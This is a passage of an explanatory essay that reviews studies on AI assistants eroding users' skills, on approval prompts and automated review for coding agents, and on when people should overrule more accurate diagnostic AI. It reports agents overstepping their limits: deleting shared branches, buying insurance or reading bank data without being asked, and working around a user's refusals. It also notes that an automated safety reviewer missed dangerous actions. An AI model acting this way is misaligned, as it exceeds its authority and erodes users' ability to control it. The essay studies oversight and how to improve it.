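| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find errors or check the code, again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
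| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

People chose these patterns themselves, so the table can't reliably show how to use AI without harming one's skills. Someone who already has a good grasp of programming can get by with a few questions about concepts, while someone who is lost may ask the AI to fix one error after another. The first person would probably have scored higher with any tool. The groups are also tiny, and the score of 86% comes from two people.

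A more reliable lesson may be that typing out the AI's code makes little difference to learning, because people who did so scored about the same as people who pasted it. This comparison wasn't randomised either, but it suggests that slowing people down won't teach them much unless they use the time to think.

The experiment lasted about an hour, and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so the results can't show what people would know after months of work with Trio. Participants were told to finish as fast as they could, which may have encouraged them to hand over the work to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to do more harm than a chat assistant because they require even less work from the user, but they did not test one. Both researchers worked with Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, so the result is contrary to the company's commercial interest.

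Their early pilots showed how hard it can be to get people to practise unaided. In the first, 35% of those assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, stricter warnings brought this down only to about 25%.

### Giving up sooner

People who get used to quick answers may also become less willing to struggle with a problem. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. One group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, then lost it without warning for the last three. The other group never had AI. Anyone could skip a problem, and nobody lost money for a wrong answer.

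| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Effect (d) | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could pass that test by asking the AI. The second experiment based exclusions on a test taken without AI, and the effect shrank by more than half. The difference in skipping was also no longer statistically significant. The better estimate for fractions is therefore −0.20.

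The drop may reflect motivation more than ability. People who had just lost a convenient tool might have been annoyed, and they had no financial reason to try hard. Lower motivation would still matter for oversight, because a supervisor who could find an error but doesn't look for it will miss it. Liu and colleagues tested participants within minutes, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

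In the second experiment, the harm was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI.

Another result in the same experiment is a reason for caution about treating this as strong support for asking for hints. The 37 people who had access to AI but said they hadn't used it solved 89%, while those who never had access solved 77%. Both groups had worked through the problems alone, so using AI can't explain the 12-point gap. The people who turned down the help were probably already more able or more determined, even though the groups had not differed significantly on the earlier test. The gap between people who asked for answers and people without AI was also 12 points, and at least some of it could come from differences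 in who chooses to ask.

### Time spent thinking alone

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate how often people ask for help from how much they think for themselves. In the study, 124 American graduates solved logic puzzles by using five clues to put six objects in order. They did some puzzles alone, then worked for 20 minutes during which some of them could request help, then did more alone. A correct solution earned one point. Each request revealed the correct position of one object and deducted 0.1 points for one group and 0.18 for another.

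People who worked longer before first asking for help in the 20-minute middle phase improved more. According to the researchers' model, one extra minute of independent work was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers at the end. The number of requests did not predict improvement. This makes sense if a person who struggles for three minutes and then asks for two hints learns more than one who asks for a single hint immediately.

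The randomised part of the experiment only weakly supports this idea. Everyone got faster with practice, but the group with cheap help improved by 1.32 correct objects per minute, compared with 1.95 for the group with no help. That difference was not significant by the usual standard. The three groups were equally accurate on the final puzzles, but people who had been offered cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had had no AI. The researchers did not assign anyone to think alone for a set time, so people who enjoy puzzles may have both thought longer and improved more.

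### Better programs, poorer memory

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) measured what 55 computer science students in Sydney remembered about their work and how much they felt it was their own. The students had 30 minutes to complete three short programs. One group used ChatGPT, and the other used Google with its AI features turned off. Everyone then answered ten questions about the programs from memory, and answered the same questions again two days later.

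| | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the programs | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Share of the code students called their own | 45% | 81% |

Both groups forgot very little over the two days, so the students with ChatGPT had learned less rather than forgotten faster. They had also spent less time on the programs (16.4 minutes compared with 24.1), which may be enough to explain the gap. They might have caught up by studying for the eight minutes they saved.

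The students' low sense of ownership seems fairly accurate. Fifteen of the 29 students who used ChatGPT had pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted its solution, while the other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. Bergh and Vassar did not compare the recall of these two groups. The quiz tested memory of three programs and some general concepts, not whether students could write a new program unaided. Bergh and Vassar cite an earlier study of beginners learning Python in which AI improved the students' programs but did not significantly affect what they retained, either immediately or a week later.

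### When access to AI helped people learn

Other experiments found that people learned more with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some of 211 students access to an assistant and then tested everyone under supervision without it. Fan (2026) reports in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that the students given access scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and that most of this gain remained a week later. The benefit was concentrated among students who used the assistant to explain concepts. Students who used it to generate text lost their gains when it was taken away.

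Those students chose how to use the assistant, just as the programmers learning Trio did. But the overall gain came from a randomized comparison, so AI does not always weaken unaided performance. The average effect in any experiment may depend largely on how many people ask for explanations rather than answers.

A trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) is more informative because it randomised the kind of help students received. About 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4, with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, or with no AI. Students who used ordinary GPT-4 scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without help. Students who used the hint version scored 127% higher in practice and did not do detectably worse on the exam.

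The first result shows that a tool can improve people's work while making them worse at doing it alone. The second suggests that the tool's design can prevent much of this harm, but it doesn't show that students learned more from hints than from ordinary practice. Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 968 people practise empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them, and their skills improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. The AI left all the practice to the participants, so the result is compatible with Bainbridge's argument.

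### What would settle the question

Fan calls the underlying problem the "stock–formation gap". AI companies have records of millions of conversations, which show how people use the expertise they already have (the stock). The records don't show whether anyone is gaining expertise (formation), because nobody tests the users without AI. For example, Anthropic's finding that experts succeeded more often with Claude Code suggests that expertise is valuable now, but it doesn't show whether people who use Claude Code are becoming experts.

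Anthropic also classified about 47% of 574,740 student conversations as ones in which the student gave an instruction and took the output with little further engagement. This looks like the behaviour that went with poor results in the experiments. However, some of those students may have already known the material or had no need to learn it.

Fan proposes a research programme that would combine the strengths of usage records and experiments. A decisive test would need at least the following:

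- **Random assignment to a way of using AI.** Some people would get answers, others hints or feedback on their own attempts. Researchers would also have to check what people did, because someone can click through hints without thinking, or study a finished answer carefully.
- **Tests without AI, before and after.** These should include new problems, since a person may remember one solution without being able to adapt it.
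- **A long follow-up.** Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes, and Bergh and Vassar after two days. Even the longest delay among the experiments Fan reviews that tested unaided recall, 45 days in a study by Barcaui, is short compared with the years it takes to become a good programmer or radiologist.

Such a test would also need many more people than Shen and Tamkin's study, which had 26 in each group. Fan recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, because ordinary use is messier than an experiment. Even a simple comparison of two groups needs about 400 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, and nearly 1,600 in each for an effect of 0.1.

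### Which skills a supervisor needs

Even if using an assistant is proven to erode a skill, the loss might not matter. People have given up many skills to machines with little regret. Few accountants today, for example, could add a long column of figures as fast as their predecessors. If an assistant is always available and does the work well, its users may do better to learn other skills than to practice working without it.

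This is a good reply for skills whose failures are easy to spot by other means. Shen and Tamkin partly accept it, and they left questions about writing code out of their quiz because a web search or an AI can easily correct syntax errors. They tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which people need to check what an AI has written. The gap they found is therefore harder to dismiss as the loss of an obsolete skill.

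We can decide whether a skill is safe to lose by asking whether someone without it would still notice when the assistant was wrong. An accountant no longer needs to add quickly, but still needs a rough idea of the total to catch a misplaced decimal point. The secretary of the tennis club needed to know that data saved in one browser stays in that browser, but not how to write a booking page.

In colonoscopy, software can mark only what the camera shows, so the doctor must still know how to clean the bowel and look behind its folds. The software can largely take over the skill of spotting adenomas on the screen, until it misses one or stops working. Catherine Menon, another expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, gives the example of a cyber-attack that makes the AI unavailable. A hospital could prepare for that by having doctors do some colonoscopies without AI, as Bainbridge suggested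 for plant operators. Preparing for a missed adenoma is harder, because the doctor doesn't know when the skill is needed.

It is less clear whether people can learn to judge work they have never done. The highest scores went to the two programmers who had AI write their code and then asked it questions until they understood the code, so perhaps people can. But debugging seems to depend more on practice. Today's experienced programmers learned it through years of fixing their own mistakes without an assistant. As assistants improve, beginners will see fewer errors, and the ones that remain will probably be harder to find.

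## Does approving an agent's steps amount to control?

A programmer who can still recognise a bad change also needs a chance to stop it. Coding agents offer that chance through approval prompts, which request permission for a particular step. Claude Code, for example, requests permission by default before it runs a command or modifies a file. The user can refuse, so they have at least the minimum power a decision maker needs. How well they can use that power depends on what the prompt shows them.

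### What a prompt shows and what it leaves out

Most approval prompts show a command, which can be a poor guide to its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, and found that uninformative prompts had contributed to 31 of them. In one example from the paper, a user told Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace a word in a file. Codex requested approval for a dense script containing a check, an edit and a search, although its only effect was to change that word. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it means running whatever code setup.py contains. People mostly publish such reports when something goes wrong, so the 290 cases can't be used to estimate how often prompts mislead people.

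A user may also understand a command without realising that it goes further than they meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, but the user may have meant only those on their own computer. An approval prompt to delete old branches would have seemed to match the user's request exactly.

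A step that breaks the user's instructions can look harmless. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) imagine someone who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name is ordinary, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see that sending it would break the instruction.

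The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
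| The exact action, the original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the rate of harmful approvals was an estimated 7.9 percentage points lower than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 harmful requests with each design.

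The more informative prompts also took about twice as long to answer. At these speeds, 200 prompts would take 54 minutes with the short description and 111 minutes if they stated the consequence. Harmful requests were probably far more common than in ordinary use, as was wrong advice in the mammogram experiment, so participants had more reason to stay alert.

### What a 93% acceptance rate can tell us

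Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of approval prompts, and warns that approving so many leads to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to what they approve. Fatigue is plausible, but the 93% doesn't prove it, because most of the requests may have been harmless. A careful person would also approve an agent's repeated requests to run the same safe test.

Some evidence suggests that most of what agents do is low-stakes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built on Claude, and a classifier labeled only 0.8% of them irreversible. This is only a rough guide, because a reversible action can still do harm and these weren't the requests behind the 93% figure.

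Suppose an agent sends 200 prompts, two of them harmful. Three people could accept nearly the same share and protect themselves to very different degrees:

| How the person decides | Prompts accepted | Harmful steps let through, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses 7% at random | 93% | 1.9 |
| Judges as accurately as Hossain's volunteers did with the short description | 91% | 1.1 |
| Refuses both harmful requests and 12 others | 93% | 0 |

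Suppose the person sees only ten of the 200 prompts, and those ten include both harmful ones. If the person reads carefully and catches 80% of harmful requests, an average of 0.4 get through. This is a large improvement over random refusal, with a twentieth of the interruptions. But it requires someone or something that can choose the right ten. If the ten were chosen at random, about 1.9 harmful steps would get through, as before.

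An automated reviewer could choose which requests the person sees, but it would make mistakes too. The one Anthropic built for Claude Code missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. If a selector missed harmful requests at that rate and the person still caught 80% of those they saw, about 0.7 harmful requests would get through. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with its reviewer where the stakes are high. However, Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents and found that they often made users choose between frequent prompts and automated review that users could not inspect or control very well.

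The 80% is also an assumption, and one experiment gives reason to doubt it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading bank transactions. People asked to approve or reject every action blocked 60% of this overreach. For another group, an AI model automatically approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the person. This group blocked only 54% of the overreach, even though it had fewer prompts to review.

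Fewer prompts could still help in longer sessions. People took less than two and a half minutes on average to answer eighteen prompts, which is hardly long enough to tire anyone. But the result suggests that people don't automatically judge better when they see fewer prompts.

### Interrupting instead of approving

People can also supervise an agent by letting it work and stopping it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's study of autonomy found that Claude Code users do this more as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had reached 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), up from 5% among people with around ten sessions.

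Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are still supervising, but by a different method. That may be right. Someone who knows the agent's habits could learn more from watching the whole job than from reading each command separately. However, at least four other things could have contributed to the rise:

- **Objections may have moved.** A person who approves each step can refuse a bad one without interrupting. When they turn on automatic approval, they have to interrupt to make the same objection.
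- **The tasks may have become harder.** Anthropic points out that harder tasks would naturally need more human input.
- **The default setting favours prompts.** New users start with manual approval, so some of the change may simply reflect people discovering the other setting.
- **The experienced users were unusual.** The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day.

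Many interruptions also had little to do with catching mistakes. Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, people were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, people already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If these proportions hold for experienced users, those users interrupted to correct or inform the agent in only about 3% of turns.

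Among its own staff, by contrast, Anthropic found that the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats both this fall and the rise among customers as encouraging. Both could be, but then the number of interventions can't show how well people supervise. To judge that, we would need to know how many harmful steps the agent attempted and how many of them the person stopped.

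Watching an agent also becomes harder as its work becomes more complex. Among agents built by Anthropic's customers, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of actions on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the classifier used to measure this sometimes detected a person where there was none.

Anthropic concludes that laws shouldn't require people to approve every action, since this would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. It would prefer regulators to ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. The company sells agents and benefits from fewer restrictions, but the weak performance of ordinary approval prompts supports its argument. The argument works best for steps that people can undo. Nobody can take back an email once the agent has sent it, so the user needs to decide on steps like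 that beforehand.

### What developers do with the prompts

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues studied how software practitioners handle these requests at work. They interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so they may be less careful in practice.

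About 77% of them, though, looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Many were therefore already trying to pick out the ten prompts that matter. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but it fails when a harmful request looks routine, as the request to send report.csv to an approved auditor would.

Refusing a request didn't always settle what the agent could do, either. One developer refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on in another way. The developer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Agents are supposed to look for alternatives, so Codex may have done nothing wrong. But someone who refuses to let an agent open a password file might be ruling out only that file, or anything that needs a password. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools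 let users specify which they mean.

They also warn against treating repeated approvals as evidence of a preference. Some systems use a user's past answers to decide which requests to approve in future. One interviewee had stopped caring after seeing many similar prompts, and another approved requests without much thought when in a hurry. A system that learned from these answers would approve later requests based on choices made with little attention.

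### Steps, plans and consequences

Approving each step is one way for a person to share decisions with an agent. The person can also approve a plan before the work starts, or decide which consequences are acceptable.

| What the person approves | What they can judge | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each step | One command or edit | What the steps add up to |
| A plan | The approach, before the work exists | Choices the agent makes while carrying it out |
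| A consequence | What the agent will delete, send, spend or read | Details hidden by a broad description |

Plans suit the way people already work with coding agents, since Anthropic found that users make most of the planning decisions but few of the execution decisions. A plan also needs one careful reading instead of 200 quick ones. But the tennis club's secretary could have approved a plan to "save bookings and show them in the calendar" without learning that the bookings would be stored in only one browser, so people may need to check the work at later points too. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 people preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, when an early mistake may have spoiled everything after it. That preference doesn't show that they caught more mistakes.

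A third group in Yan's experiment set rules about consequences, and blocked only 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% among people who approved every action. Before the simulated day began, the 35 people in this group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Such rules might have seemed the best of the three approaches, because people care more about losing a file than about the command that deletes it.

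The rules did little because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, leaving most decisions open. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead, a person had approved 133 when asked, and only 15 had run automatically under an "allow" rule. For private information, "never" would have blocked all the overreach without stopping anything the user needed, but only ten of the 35 people chose it. People didn't know what the agent would attempt, so keeping their options open was reasonable.

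It is less clear why the people with rules then said yes so often. They approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action. Perhaps having set rules made them feel protected, but we can't tell from the experiment. Yan also added people to the group with rules after the random assignment had ended. The gap was similar without them, though that left only 16 people with rules.

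People can approve overreach and still be in control. Someone who didn't ask for travel insurance may be glad of the offer and make a real decision to spend $12 on it. Participants may also have approved more requests because nothing was at stake in the simulation. The findings are more worrying for actions such as reading private messages, which people with "ask" rules approved in 17 of 23 cases. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, with no reliable differences between groups, so designers can't use that feeling to tell which system protects people better.

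Zhong and colleagues propose showing people the results of an agent's work before its changes take effect. Their system holds back every change to the user's files, then lists what the agent has added, altered, renamed or deleted. The user can accept or discard the changes. While the agent works, the system asks only about sensitive access, such as reading a private key. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and needed less input from the user.

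Holding back an agent's changes to files until the user reviews them would let the user judge actual effects instead of unreadable commands. This would matter most for serious mistakes. In 40% of the misuse reports with a known outcome, the user had losses they couldn't fully recover from. But a long list of changed files may be as tiring to read as a series of prompts, and keeping a mistake reversible doesn't ensure that anyone will notice it. Holding back file changes also can't undo a payment or an email.

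### When there is too much to review

In most software companies, developers submit each finished change as a pull request, which a colleague still reviews before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

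As the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled, the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews with a written comment fell from 39% of pull requests to 21%, while human approvals without a comment stayed near 50%.

The company's pull requests had roughly tripled, so the number of commented reviews rose even though their share fell. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, so the smaller share doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers were becoming lazy. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed must have grown about ninefold, from 11 to 99 for every 100 that the company used to produce.

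Despite this, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and it suggests that many of the missing reviews would not have prevented a reversal. It is weaker evidence that the code was sound, because developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem. The figures leave out faults that nobody has found or that people fixed in other ways, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. They also come from a single company, an unusually favourable case with no limits on spending for AI tools.

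The reversal rate is even weaker evidence of control, because a change that no reviewer chose can still work perfectly, just as an accurate assistant can be right for a user who accepts everything. A missing review doesn't prove that nobody decided, since the developer who submitted the change may have planned it carefully and read every line. An approval without a comment is also ambiguous. Like a typed "yes" in a transcript, it doesn't show how carefully the person considered what they approved.

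Reviewers may be concentrating on the decisions that matter most. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed developers at a large multinational company. Of the 322 who answered a question about how their reviewing had changed, 71% said it now focused more on matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this because AI had dealt with the minor faults. But the researchers also found that heavier workloads were contributing to this shift and could lead to shallow or skipped reviews.

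Researchers could test whether reviewers control what a company releases by measuring how often their objections change the code and how often they catch deliberately planted faults.

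## If the AI is more accurate, why should the person decide?

A reviewer whose objections change the code has some control over it, but the code improves only if the objections are right. When an assistant makes better choices than the person checking it, that person's control can make the result worse. The problem is most serious in medicine, where the mistake harms the patient rather than the doctor who insisted on deciding.

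### How far ahead the AI can be

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 American doctors had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and half had only the usual sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

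That gap may exaggerate how much better GPT-4 was at medicine. The researchers had carefully developed its prompt, while the doctors had to write their own. The scoring also gave no points for missing answers, which probably favoured the model because it fills in every box, while a doctor in a hurry may leave some blank. The estimate is also imprecise because the researchers ran the model only three times on each case. Its estimated lead over the doctors without AI was 16 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 30. In the later trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors with a customised GPT-4 came within five points of the AI alone.

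Newer systems have a much larger lead on hard cases. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO, and announced it under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the same research, describes how 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* were turned into simulated consultations. The doctor or AI starts with a summary of two or three sentences, then asks questions, orders tests and eventually commits to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file reveals only the information requested. If the file has no result for a requested test, the model invents a plausible one, because "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order.

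In MAI-DxO, one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks for slips. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results from the *Science* paper:

| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
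| 304 complex cases | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

These were individual general physicians, who would normally refer such a puzzling patient to a specialist, and Microsoft didn't test specialist teams. But the emergency cases were less unusual, and the system still did far better.

A study at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston used records of actual emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that the researchers graded an OpenAI model's diagnoses at three moments, from the patient's arrival to admission. According to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), the model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, and doctors in 55%. This lead is smaller, but anyone choosing on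 accuracy alone would still choose the model.

### What a veto costs

If the AI diagnoses and the doctor steps in only when it seems wrong, the doctor improves accuracy only by rarely vetoing correct answers. In 100 cases like Microsoft's hardest, the AI gets 83 right and 17 wrong. Suppose a doctor vetoes half of the mistakes and then finds the correct diagnosis 36% of the time. That corrects about three cases, so vetoing more than about three of the 83 correct answers, or one in 27, does more harm than good. If the AI improved to 95 correct answers, the limit would be roughly one in 100. The family doctors in Madrid who saw a correct suggestion from their copilot still gave a different first diagnosis about 18% of the time.

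The objection applies even to well-meaning people with better-than-chance judgement, who can still make the decisions they oversee worse. The more accurate the AI becomes, the better they must be at recognising its mistakes to avoid this. If their error leaves a treatable infection undiagnosed, the patient gains nothing from knowing that a person made the final choice.

The calculation assumes that the doctor replaces the AI's answer with their own. A doctor who doubts the answer can instead order another test or call a colleague. If the doubt is mistaken, this wastes time and money, but the patient usually still gets the right diagnosis. It is therefore much easier to defend letting doctors delay and check than letting them substitute their own judgement.

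### Human and AI together

Experiments in many fields suggest that the loss is common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured how well people and AI performed alone and together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. On average, the combinations did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

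| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of human or AI alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something open-ended | +0.19 (could be due to chance) |
| AI better than the human alone | −0.54 |
| Human better than the AI alone | +0.46 |

The clear exception was tasks that people already did better than the AI. One group of researchers used the same set-up for several tasks, each with an AI that was right 73% of the time. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI alone was more accurate. At identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves. If so, human judgement adds most on tasks that people do better than the AI, and this benefit will shrink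 as AI overtakes people at more tasks.

Creative tasks were a weaker exception. They did significantly better than decision tasks, but there were only 34 results, and their average gain wasn't clearly above zero.

Most of these experiments predate today's generative AI, so the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, repeated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). They had AI agents find and read the studies, 420 papers in all, and checked samples of the agents' work. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (−0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). Only 54 experiments had tested the AI alone, so the second result rests on less evidence than the number of papers suggests. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This exploratory comparison between studies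 didn't directly test dividing the work, but it fits the suspicion that having a person redo the AI's whole decision is a poor use of that person.

Researchers also learn only after the experiment whether the person or the AI is more accurate. A clinic that doesn't yet know whether its software beats its doctors on its own patients may sensibly prefer a combination of the two that is second best whichever turns out to be more accurate.

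### Five reasons for a person to decide

The reasons people give for keeping a human in charge support different kinds of control, and better AI weakens only some of them.

| Reason | What it supports | As AI improves |
|---|---|---|
| People know facts the system lacks | A veto, for someone who has such a fact | Weakens as systems receive more information |
| Goals and values are for people to set | Human goal-setting, but no veto over matters of fact | Holds |
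| Someone must answer for the result | Control over whether and how to use the system | Holds |
| Rare failures need someone to notice them | A veto or a way to stop the system | Failures get rarer but harder to notice |
| Deciding has value in itself | A veto, and sometimes doing the work unaided | Holds, where the result is mainly one's own affair |

The most practical reason is that the person may have facts the AI lacks. A doctor may see that a patient looks far sicker than their notes suggest. Microsoft's simulation removed this advantage by giving both sides the same facts in writing, so it may overstate how much more accurate the AI would be at a bedside. The company plans what should be a fairer test at Beth Israel, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors who evaluate the same patients independently.

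But a person who knows something relevant can often just tell the system, and if it then corrects its answer, the person doesn't need to overrule it. The case for a veto is strongest when there is no time to explain, or when the system doesn't use the fact it was given. That case will apply less often as software processes audio from consultations and examines patients through cameras, but it will probably never disappear, because patients tell some things only to a person they trust.

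Goals are different because greater accuracy can't settle them. In the preprint by Nori and colleagues, one version of MAI-DxO got 79.9% of the hard cases right at an estimated cost of $2,397 per patient, and another got 85.5% right at an estimated $7,184. Moving from the first to the second costs about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. Even a perfect diagnostician would need someone to decide whether that is worth paying, because the answer depends on what else the money could do and how much unpleasant testing patients are willing to go through.

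The same is true of a patient choosing between a treatment that may add some months of life and one that leaves them well enough to travel. The decision belongs to the patient, so this reason gives the doctor no special authority. An AI might learn to predict what such patients choose, perhaps better than their relatives can, which would help if the patient were unconscious. If the patient can speak, a prediction based on similar people can't replace their own choice, because the prediction wouldn't change if this patient changed their mind.

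However, setting the goals is a smaller role than it sounds. The tennis club's secretary set the goals for the booking page but still lost control of an important one when the agent chose the storage. A person who leaves the technical work to an AI keeps authority over the goals only if the AI brings back the choices that turn out to affect those goals.

Holding someone accountable for the result doesn't require a human veto over each case, though people often argue that it does. Hospitals already answer for laboratory machines even though nobody rechecks each reading. A hospital can also answer for a diagnostic system's mistakes if it tests the system, decides which patients to use it for and can withdraw it. This is compatible with the tracing condition of meaningful human control, which someone other than the user can meet. Accountability does rule out an arrangement in which the vendor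 blames the hospital, the hospital blames the doctor and the doctor had no way of knowing the system was wrong.

The argument from rare failures applies more directly to individual cases. Even an excellent system may fail badly when a sensor breaks, a new disease appears or someone attaches the wrong patient's record, and an automated checker built on a similar model may miss the same errors. Periodic audits can miss them too. Suppose a fault harms one in 500 patients at a hospital that sees 10,000 a year. An audit of a random 5% of cases would include, on average, only one of the 20 patients harmed, whereas a clinician sees every one of them.

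However, people who encounter these failures don't always notice them. The experienced British readers missed more cancers when they used software that had left those cancers unmarked, and Bainbridge's argument suggests that the problem will grow as failures become rarer. This reason therefore supports giving a veto to people who have shown that they can detect the failures in question, and finding another safeguard when they haven't.

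Finally, people may want to decide even when they would decide less well. The players in the sliding-block experiment wanted to control most of the moves, so a perfect solver that played the whole game would not have given them what they wanted. An essay meant to express its writer's opinion fails if the opinion came from autocomplete, even if it is well argued. This reason holds no matter how accurate the AI becomes, but it only justifies letting people take risks with their own affairs. It doesn't justify a radiologist missing more cancers because they prefer to work alone.

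### Blame without control

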